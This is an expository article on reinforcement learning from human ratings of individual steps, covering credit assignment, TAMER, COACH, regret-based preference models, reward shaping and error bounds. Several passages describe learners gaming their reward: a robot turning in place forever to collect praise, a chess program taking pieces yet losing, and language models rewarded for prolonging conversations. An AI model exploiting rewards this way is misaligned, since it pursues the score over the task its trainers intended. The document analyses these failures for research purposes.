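# Learning from human ratings of individual steps when results come much later

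## Judging a step before its result is known

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives numerical scores called rewards, and changes its behaviour to get more of them. In many tasks, the reward that matters comes long after the actions that led to it. A chess player makes dozens of moves before anyone has won, and a language model may write pages of working before it reaches an answer that someone can check.

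A trainer can give the learner an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, such as a won game or a correct answer. Or a person who knows the task can give step ratings, scoring each action without waiting for the result. Backgammon programs of the 1980s learned from an expert's scores for individual moves, and some language models now learn from process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution.

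Ratings arrive sooner than results, and there are far more of them. But the value of a step depends on what it leads to, which the rater doesn't know yet and has to estimate. How useful the ratings are depends largely on how well people make this estimate and on what exactly they think they are estimating.

### Credit assignment

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, called this difficulty the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess involves a vast number of decisions but ends in one success or failure, and the credit for that result has to be divided among the decisions. Minsky thought that each of a million decisions could be given a millionth of the credit only if they hardly depended on one another, and that machines of that sort are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Minsky also quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who found it "extremely doubtful"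 that a bare win, loss or draw carries enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available.

Minsky used Friedberg's program-writing machine as a cautionary example. The machine generated random programs of 64 instructions for tasks such as computing the logical AND of two bits. Whenever a program worked, each of its instructions became more likely to appear in the same place again. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. Minsky argued that the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together, so rewarding them one at a time can't be expected to work well. He concluded that complex problems need a definition of success "in some rich local sense". Rating steps is one way to supply it, but raters can face the same problem, because a step that makes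 sense only in combination with others may look pointless by itself.

Researchers now use the term temporal credit assignment when decisions are made in sequence. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as learning from a finite amount of experience how much an action influences an outcome. Feedback in most decision problems is late and noisy and carries little information about causes, so a lucky result is hard to tell from a skilful one. In one of their examples, the agent's first action alone determines whether it gets the reward. If a trainer spreads the reward evenly over a successful run, the later actions get credit even though they had no effect on the result.

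Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, distinguished two reasons why delayed reward makes learning hard. No teacher indicates the right output at each step, and the learner must divide credit and blame among everything that led to the result. A person who rates steps acts as the teacher. The rater also takes over the task of dividing credit and blame, and must do it by judgment before the result is known.

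### Late and sparse, or early and fallible

Outcome rewards become less informative as tasks get longer, as they have. Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that language-model agents' runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). In one setup for repairing real software, runs averaged about 64 turns. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, a score for the whole run penalises dozens of correct later actions as much as the mistake.

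The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates how little a model can learn from a single pass-or-fail result. Such a result carries at most one bit of information, and reaches that limit only when the model succeeds about half the time. On a task that takes a million tokens, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token, compared with roughly 3 bits per token for next-token prediction, even late in training. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the essay notes that graded rewards for partial success carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. By the same arithmetic, a yes-or-no rating on each of 64 turns would raise the limit from one bit to 64.

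The learner also has trouble using the little feedback it gets. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others in the run, so estimates of how to improve grow noisier as the horizon lengthens. In *The Horizon Gap*, which covers 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that signals based only on outcomes also become less informative as the horizon lengthens, and that researchers respond by creating denser signals for individual steps.

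Some tasks produce no outcome on a useful timescale. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the examples of forecasting over decades and public policy, where gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". People still act sensibly in such cases. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Ought contrasts choosing actions that look good in hindsight with choosing actions that look good to a supervisor beforehand.

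In work on language models, the usual terms are outcome supervision and process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome supervision as supervising the final result, and process supervision as supervising each step of the reasoning, including the last one, which gives the answer. Process supervision is expensive because its annotators have to understand the task. Uesato and colleagues used only one set of school mathematics problems because recruiting such annotators has a large upfront cost.

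The more serious problem is that raters can misjudge a step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. Anyone rating each move as it was played would have given this one a low rating, and a learner that followed those ratings would have had no reason to play it.

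Bias in experts' ratings is a different problem from the noise in outcome rewards, which more data can reduce. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because a biased estimate can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. They are writing about value estimates that a program learns, but the same applies to human ratings. If every expert undervalues the same kind of move, collecting more ratings will only reinforce the learner's mistake.

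In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, never for subgoals such as taking pieces, because it might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. They add in a footnote that the program's initial policy or initial value estimates are a better place for a designer's knowledge of good play. So a person's judgement of a step can enter training as a reward, which is added to the other rewards, or as an estimate of the result the step will lead to. The danger Sutton and Barto describe arises when the judgement is used as a reward.

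### Value, action value and advantage

To say what a step rating should estimate, one needs a few definitions. A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action the learner takes in each situation, or with what probability it takes each one. The return, G, is the sum of all rewards from a given point to the end. Chance and later choices both affect the return, so the useful quantities are averages, written E for "expected". For a situation s and an action a:

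V_π(s) = E[G, starting from s and following π]

Q_π(s, a) = E[G, starting from s, taking a, and following π afterwards]

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

V is the value of the situation, Q the action value, and A the advantage. Schulman and colleagues say the advantage measures whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. A learner that improves by small adjustments should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

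All three carry the subscript π, which is easy to overlook. An action's value depends on what the player does next. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a hole of golf, counting each stroke as a reward of −1. For a player who only ever putts, the tee has a value of −6, because reaching the hole takes six putts. A sand trap has a value of minus infinity for the same player, since putting can't get the ball out. A player who chooses clubs better can hit the ball out, so the same position is only a minor setback.

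Anyone who rates a step assumes some later behaviour, whether they notice it or not. The continuation policy is the policy that the rater assumes will act after the step.

### SAFE and SACRIFICE

For example, in a two-stage game, the player first chooses between two moves, SAFE and SACRIFICE. SAFE gains 2 points now and 1 point later, no matter how the player continues. SACRIFICE loses 1 point now, then gains 10 points if the player continues as well as possible, but only 2 if the player continues weakly.

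| What the rater has in mind | SAFE | SACRIFICE | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present gain only | 2 | −1 | SAFE |
| Weak play afterwards | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | SAFE |
| Best play afterwards | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 + 10 = 9 | SACRIFICE |

One rater scores SACRIFICE 3 points worse than SAFE, another 2 points worse, and a third 6 points better. All three did the arithmetic correctly, but one scored only the immediate reward, and the other two gave correct action values for different continuation policies. A trainer who asks only "how good is this move?" could get any of these answers, because the question doesn't specify whether to count later rewards or which policy to assume.

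Suppose the learner currently picks each move half the time. If weak play follows, the starting position is worth (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so SAFE has an advantage of +1 and SACRIFICE of −1. If best play follows, the position is worth (3 + 9) / 2 = 6, and the advantages are −3 and +3. The ratings therefore push the learner toward SAFE in the first case and toward SACRIFICE in the second.

Real players fall somewhere between best play and weak play. If a player finds the best continuation with probability p and otherwise plays weakly, SACRIFICE is worth −1 + 10p + 2(1 − p) = 1 + 8p, which is more than 3 when p is above one quarter. A rater who assumes best play therefore gives good advice to a player above that level and bad advice, at least for the next game, to a player below it.

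Waiting for the outcome doesn't remove the dependence on later play. A weak player who tries both moves ends with 3 points from SAFE and 1 from SACRIFICE, and learns to play SAFE. That suits the player's current skill, but SACRIFICE may still be the better move when followed by stronger play. Training methods for language-model agents have the same problem when they compute step scores from results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaStep* that the return after a step also depends on the actions that follow it, and their method gives a step's own score less weight where later randomness accounts for most of the variation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proposes mixing coarse credit for the whole run with finer but noisier credit for each step, in proportions set separately for each decision.

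A rater can be useful without giving exact numbers, because choosing a move depends only on the order of the scores. Someone who scored SAFE at 5 and SACRIFICE at 6 would be well off the true values of 3 and 9 but would still pick the right move for a strong player. When two moves are close in value, though, even a small error can reverse their order. Tesauro gives an example in which two moves win with probability 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates these at 0.842 and 0.843 is almost exactly right about both but ranks the worse move first. Estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 are far less accurate but put the moves in the right order.

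### Short-sighted training, far-sighted scores

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the situation that follows. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0, later rewards have no effect, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". Myopic optimisation therefore means training each action only on its own score. The optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead a reward can be and still influence an action, is limited to the present step.

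A myopic learner can still act with foresight if its scores reflect foresight. If the trainer scores moves by their immediate gains, 2 for SAFE and −1 for SACRIFICE, the learner plays SAFE. If the scores come from someone who foresees best play and rates the moves 3 and 9, it plays SACRIFICE, even though it is trained only to maximise the score of the first move. Farquhar and colleagues build on this in a method that adds an overseer's estimate of an action's future usefulness to the immediate reward and optimises the sum one step at a time. The learner's long-term plans then come from what the overseer expects to work, so they have the same gaps as the overseer's foresight.

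Much of the planning thus moves from the learner to the rater, which raises three questions. When are people's ratings good enough for a learner that maximizes only its next rating to become a strong player? Where do the ratings mislead the learner about a step's long-term value? And how well do the proposed remedies work, such as playing a step out to the end before rating it, or training on approval alone?

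## What a human rating of a step measures

A trainer watches a program take a step and presses a key worth +1. As in the SAFE and SACRIFICE game, that number could be an immediate reward, an action value or an advantage. If it is a reward, the learner should look for the steps that give the largest total reward. If it is an action value, the learner should take the step with the highest value. If it is an advantage, the learner should take the step more often when the number is positive and less often when it is negative. Trainers rarely say which they mean, so researchers have had to infer it from the ratings.

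### TAMER: predict the rating, then take the best step

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) treated the rating of a step as a judgment that already accounts for the step's later effects. In their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the learner keeps a model that predicts the trainer's rating of each available step, and it takes the step with the highest predicted rating. When the trainer presses a key, the learner compares the rating with its prediction and corrects the model by a fraction of the error. It leaves the model unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

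The reasoning is that an attentive trainer has already done the credit assignment by weighing a step's long-term effects before rating it. The trainer responds almost at once, so the rating is a label for that step, and learning from it is ordinary supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. Knox and Stone thought searching for the largest sum of future ratings would waste computation, since the ratings already define a policy. Only a small timing problem remains. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to get up a hill, the program acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions. The learner therefore spreads each rating over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

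Nine people trained TAMER learners to play Tetris. By the third game, the learners cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the other methods compared cleared five or fewer. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their learner's play any further. This limit may come from the trainers or from the simple linear model that represented their ratings.

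### Positive circuits: what happens when a learner adds ratings up

Knox and Stone later tested the other reading, in which a rating is a reward and the learner maximises the sum of these rewards. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they noticed that nearly all earlier projects had used low discount factors for human ratings, such as 0.7 or 0.75, whereas designers who program a reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Nobody had noted or explained this pattern before.

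Their explanation starts from trainers' tendency to give more positive than negative reward. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 did this overall, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Suppose a robot stands five steps from a goal, and the task ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the goal and +0.5 whenever the robot turns on the spot. Walking to the goal earns 5 points. Turning earns the same after ten turns, and the robot can keep turning forever. A 100-point bonus for reaching the goal only moves the break-even point to the 210th turn. Knox and Stone call a loop like this a positive circuit. A learner that maximises the plain sum of ratings will keep turning and never reach the goal.

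Discounting solves the problem only if it is heavy. When the robot is one step from the goal, it can finish for 1 point or turn forever for 0.5 / (1 − γ) points. Turning is worth more whenever γ is above 0.5, and the best policy is then to walk four steps, stop one step from the goal and turn forever. At γ = 0.99, turning forever is worth 50 points, so the trainer would have to rate the final step above 50 to make the robot take it. At γ = 0, the final step is worth 1 point and turning is worth 0.5, so the robot goes to the goal.

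Something similar happened with real ratings. Knox and Stone fitted a model to each of 19 Mountain Car trainers' ratings, then had a learner maximise each model's total predicted rating under various discount factors. When γ was 1 or close to it, the learners collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99.

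But those trainers had taught a myopic learner and might have rated a far-sighted one differently. So in another experiment, 42 people each trained a robot live in a 30-cell maze, and each robot used one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The ratings from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit, as did half of the sets of ratings in which punishment outweighed praise. Some trainers tried to adapt. One, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

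A trainer who gave only negative ratings would create no positive circuits, but the learner would then try to end the task as soon as possible, possibly by crashing. Knox and Stone instead sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal and let it keep collecting ratings. In the example, walking then earns 1 point per step indefinitely and turning earns half a point, so walking has the higher discounted total at any discount factor below 1. With this change, people trained far-sighted robots about as successfully as myopic ones.

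The far-sighted robots had also learned more. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained robots from each of ten cells off the best path. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found another way, but no robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did. So the ratings held some information about where the goal was, as well as about which steps the trainer liked, but a myopic learner could not use the information about the goal.

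This success depended on a maze small enough for the program to re-evaluate every cell about 40 times per step. With a planner that mostly updated nearby cells, as planners for larger tasks have to, robots took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the thorough planner. When Knox and Stone added a pit that also ended the task, the weaker planner did better than the thorough one, probably because it was worse at finding the positive circuits. They recommend myopic learning for current applications and leave far-sighted learning to research. In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they acknowledged that "human reward" might be the wrong name for what trainers give if a discount factor of zero turned out to be best.

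### COACH: ratings that depend on what the learner already does

A TAMER learner has a fixed target only if the same step in the same situation always gets the same rating. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that ratings change because trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, but they hadn't tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

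In one experiment, online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and +50, for lavish praise. The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others an alright dog that avoided them by a detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so the workers rated an identical first step and only the dog's history differed.

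| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. Neither a fixed reward nor an action value with a fixed continuation policy can produce that pattern.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage is a good model of such feedback. Suppose three actions have action values of 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one's advantage is about −5, although its value is still 5. The best action's advantage also shrinks from about 10 toward 0 as the learner adopts it. This would explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less and less feedback over time, although they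 may also have been getting tired.

The ratings in the dog study don't match the advantage exactly. The alright dogs had taken the detour in every round, so the step had an advantage of zero for them. Their trainers still punished it hardest, though the difference from the good dogs was not statistically significant. Perhaps the trainers were punishing a failure to improve, or comparing the dog's route with the best one they could see. The experiment is strong evidence that ratings depend on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

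If ratings are advantages, a learner can use them directly to adjust its policy. MacGlashan and colleagues call their method COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each step it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the rating, α is a small learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. A positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the learner takes common actions, and so gets ratings for them, more often.

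If f equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the slope of the expected return, and the learner ends at a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The same holds if f is the action value under the learner's current policy, because subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. Both numbers depend on the learner's policy, which in practice the trainer estimates by watching the learner.

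How the ratings were interpreted affected what a small wheeled robot learned. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was a co-author and a skilled user, so these results don't show how well a typical person would do.

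MacGlashan and colleagues also built a case where TAMER consistently unlearned a behavior. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects appeared, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it drove off. TAMER had predicted a large rating for staying and got a small one, so it lowered its estimate for staying until the estimate for driving forward was higher. Under COACH, any positive rating makes staying more likely.

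Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH for trainers whose feedback expresses a policy, a reward or an advantage, and found that it can behave sub-optimally with all three. They proposed an episodic variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges in each case. This is useful when a designer can't be sure which kind of feedback the trainer is giving.

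### Comparing short stretches of behaviour

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of scores. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and says which is better. To learn from these choices, the designer needs a formula for how people make them. Under the usual one, the partial-return model, people add up the rewards inside each segment:

P(first preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in first − sum of rewards in second)

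The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near 1.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They define the regret of a segment as the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best possible ones:

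regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −Σ A\*(s, a)

P(first preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first)

The star means the continuation policy is the best possible. A segment with only best actions has zero regret.

For example, suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment heads toward the goal and another heads away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so under the partial-return model people are equally likely to prefer either. The segment that heads away wastes two steps and requires two more to undo them, so its regret is 4. Under the regret model, people choose the segment heading toward the goal about 98% of the time. The models also differ when luck affects the result. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret because it was a poor decision.

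Knox and colleagues then tested both models on people. They taught online workers the rules of a delivery game, in which a van earns 50 points at its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses points for every square it drives over. After removing workers who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured each model's prediction error with cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 50% for guessing, about 54% for the partial-return model and about 57% for the regret model. The regret model describes the choices better, but it still leaves much of what people chose unexplained.

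The regret model and COACH both involve advantages, but they assume different policies for the steps that follow. COACH's advantage compares a step with what the learner does now, and regret compares it with the best anyone could do. The difference may arise because people training a dog have a pupil to encourage, unlike people comparing two recordings of a van. The regret model requires people to recognise the best action when they see it, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will do this less reliably where they lack expertise.

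### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people's choices reflect regret, most designers have been using the wrong formula, yet their systems often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The partial-return and regret formulas both add up a number for each step and compare the totals, so a program that fits the partial-return formula to regret-based choices learns an estimate of A\*, which the designer then uses as if it were a reward.

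If the scores are exactly A\*, the mistake of adding them up does no harm beyond wasted effort. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so future scores can never total more than 0. A learner that adds up the scores therefore can't do better than take the top-scoring step each time, whatever the discount factor.

An estimate of A\* can be too high by a constant, however, and circuits can then have positive totals again. Suppose the robot from the earlier example really loses half a point with each step. Walking toward the goal is the best action and has an advantage of 0, while turning on the spot has an advantage of −0.5, so no circuit has a positive total. Adding 1 to both numbers gives the generous trainer's +1 and +0.5. The order of the two actions is the same, so a learner that takes the top-scoring action still walks to the goal, but one that maximizes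 the sum of the scores spins forever. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal the error, because the constant raises both totals by the same amount.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, using artificial preferences that followed the regret model. They compared a learner that takes the top-scoring step with one that maximises the sum of the scores. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the highest loop total predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The summing learner avoids ending the task if any loop has a positive total and ends it if every loop has a negative total, even when that is the wrong choice.

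A partial remedy is to extend the segments that people compare with imaginary zero-reward steps after the end of each task. This pulls the top score in each situation toward 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that a bias toward or against ending the task is still common.

They apply the same reasoning to language models. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained a scoring model on people's comparisons of replies, then trained the language model to maximise the score of each reply separately, even though a conversation has many turns. If the scores are rewards, this sets the discount factor to zero for no stated reason. It is correct if they are advantages, because each score already takes the rest of the conversation into account. The distinction starts to matter when developers train across whole conversations, because adding up scores that run a little high rewards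 the model for keeping the conversation going.

### Which step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Sometimes a designer has a real outcome reward and wants to add step rewards only to speed up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation a score Φ, its potential, and adds to each step the reward

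F = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel along any path, so the additions sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every final situation has a potential of 0, this sum is the same for all complete paths from the same start, so the additions can't favour one path over another. Around a loop, they sum to 0. For the robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. A step toward the goal then gets +1, a step away gets −1, and turning on the spot gets 0. The generous trainer's +0.5 for turning can't come from any potential, because the robot is in the same place before and after.

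A wrong potential can make a program learn more slowly, but it doesn't change what the program should learn. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. If the designer instead uses the program's lead in pieces as the potential, taking a piece still earns points, but the final step of the game cancels whatever lead remains. A program that maximises the whole sum can therefore gain only by winning.

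The most helpful potential is the value under best play, V\*. Knox and colleagues point out that with this potential, the reward plus the shaping term equals the optimal advantage, so a step's immediate score contains everything the learner needs to know about that step. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on these scores than when trained on the true reward.

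Shaping protects a learner from a rater's errors only if the learner also receives the true outcome reward and looks far enough ahead to take it into account. A myopic learner ignores the later steps where the errors cancel. If its score is Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation), it moves to whichever situation has the highest Φ, the rater's potential, even when the rater has overrated that situation.

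## Why following step ratings can produce strong performance

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a row of 50 situations with a goal at the right-hand end. In each situation, two of the three possible actions move the learner left and one moves it right. A learner that picks at random takes about 10^15 steps to get from the left end to the goal, and until it arrives it has no reward to learn from. Someone who can see the goal would rate moving right highest every time, so a learner that takes the top-rated step would arrive in about 50 steps. The learner needs to consider only one step at a time because the rater has already looked ahead.

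This also works in chess, where looking ahead is much harder. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 15.3 billion move scores from Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. Each score was Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. The network learned to predict these scores, then played the legal move with the highest prediction, without searching. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves. People could never supply that many scores of that quality, but the experiment shows how well a learner can play from step scores alone.

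### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford proved a result, now known as the performance difference lemma, that explains why this works. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from the start of a task. For an old policy π, a new policy π′ and a task of T steps:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A_π(s₁, a₁) + A_π(s₂, a₂) + … + A_π(s_T, a_T)], where π′ chooses the actions

The advantages are calculated for the old policy, in the states the new policy reaches. If each step of the new policy is on average 0.02 better than what the old policy would have done in the same state, 25 steps add up to a gain of 0.5.

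Kakade and Langford proved the lemma for discounted rewards. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proves the version above by switching policies one step later each time. Let hybrid k follow the new policy for the first k steps and the old policy after that, so hybrid 0 is the old policy and hybrid T is the new one. Hybrids k − 1 and k act identically before step k, so they reach the same situations with the same probabilities. At step k, hybrid k − 1 takes the old policy's action and hybrid k takes the new policy's, and both follow the old policy from then on. Their average returns therefore differ by the average advantage of the new policy's action at step k. Adding these differences over all T steps cancels the returns of every hybrid in between and leaves J(π′) − J(π).

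The SAFE and SACRIFICE game provides a check. The old policy picks its first move at random and then plays weakly, averaging 2 points. The new policy plays SACRIFICE and then continues as well as possible, scoring 9. Under the old policy, SACRIFICE has an advantage of −1, as before. The best continuation then gains 10 points, while weak play gains 2, so the second step has an advantage of +8. The two advantages add up to 7, which is the difference between 9 and 2.

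### What errors in the ratings can cost

Suppose every rating is within e of the step's advantage under the rater's continuation policy, and the learner always takes the top-rated step. Let b be the best action in some situation and a the one the learner takes. The rating of b is at least A(b) − e. The rating of a is at least as high, and the true advantage of a can be at most e below its rating. So:

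A(a) ≥ A(b) − 2e

The continuation policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so A(b) is never negative, and the learner loses at most 2e per step. By the lemma, the learner does at most 2eT worse than the continuation policy over the whole task.

With T = 25 and e = 0.01, the learner can lose at most 0.5. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, it could win only 20% of games where the continuation policy wins 70%. But this would require the worst possible error at every step and no chance to improve on the continuation policy. Suppose that at 10 of the 25 steps, some action is 0.05 better than what the continuation policy would do. The learner gains at least 0.03 at each of these steps, or 0.3 in total, which offsets the 0.02 it might lose at each of the other 15. If those actions are more than 0.05 better, the learner is certain to outperform the continuation policy.

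The possible loss grows with the length of the task. Kakade and Langford give a similar bound for a learner that acts on approximate values of situations when later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. If the values are off by at most ε, the learner loses at most 2γε / (1 − γ). The factor 1 / (1 − γ) corresponds to the number of steps and equals 25 when γ is 0.96.

### Order matters more than accuracy

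The 2eT bound is often far too pessimistic, because an error shared by all the moves in a situation does no harm. For Tesauro's pair of example networks, the bound and the actual loss come out as follows:

| | Estimate for move A (true 0.846) | Estimate for move B (true 0.840) | Largest error, e | Possible loss, 2e | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate network | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
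| Inaccurate network | 0.719 | 0.621 | 0.219 | 0.438 | 0 |

The inaccurate network heavily underrates both moves, but most of the error cancels when it compares them, and the remaining error happens to favour the better move. Tesauro warned that a network's play might get worse with more training even as its predictions improve, because training reduces the prediction error and not the number of bad choices.

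The accurate network's mistake loses very little, since the two moves are nearly equal in value. But twenty-five such mistakes would lose a total of 0.15.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had trouble choosing between winning moves. In a winning position, several moves may all get the top score, so a move that forces checkmate in three looks the same as one that takes five. The network then chose more or less at random and could switch plans from one move to the next, which made the game longer and gave small errors more chances to matter. It sometimes drew or even lost games it had practically won. Each score was right if Stockfish played the remaining moves, because Stockfish would have gone on to win, but the network played them itself. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

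### How a learner can outplay its rater

The bound compares the learner with the rater's continuation policy, which might be the rater's own play. If raters can recognise a better step than the one they would have found themselves, a learner that takes it improves on their play. Raters might recognise such a step because judging a move they are shown doesn't require them to think of it among all the alternatives.

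Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, found that people can train a program to play better than they do. They gave TAMER a deep neural network so that it could learn from screen images, and had people train it for 15 minutes on the Atari game Bowling. Other learning methods had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training. The trainers also played the game, and their programs often beat them. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, concludes that the trainer's skill does not cap the learner's performance. The Deep TAMER result comes from only one game, though, and the method applied each rating to actions from up to four seconds earlier, so trainers may have seen where the ball was heading before they rated the throw.

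Averaging also reduces random error in the ratings. If single ratings are off by about 0.1 at random, the average of 100 independent ratings of similar steps is off by about 0.01. A learner that fits all the ratings together can therefore be more consistent than the person who gave them, though no less biased. The gains add up over the task, so the learner can end up performing much better than the rater even if no single step is exceptional.

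The chess network played worse than its rater, Stockfish. Against other programs, the network had a rating of 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the scores. Stockfish plays the move it scores highest, so it already uses the knowledge in its scores. The network could only copy those choices and add its own errors. A network would have more room to outplay a person who judges moves better than they play them.

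### One round of ratings may not be enough

Even perfect ratings guarantee only that the learner does at least as well as the continuation policy the rater assumed. In the SAFE and SACRIFICE game, if the rater assumes weak play afterwards, the learner chooses SAFE and scores 3 points, which is more than the old policy's 2 but far below the 9 available.

A second round of ratings can fix this. Suppose that in the first round the rater also rated the moves that follow SACRIFICE, so the learner has learned how to continue well after it, even though it never plays SACRIFICE itself. If the rater then assumes that this improved learner will play the remaining moves, SACRIFICE is worth 9 and the learner switches to it. If nobody rated those later moves in the first round, SACRIFICE still looks bad in the second. Programs can also repeat this kind of improvement by searching ahead, without a human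 rater.

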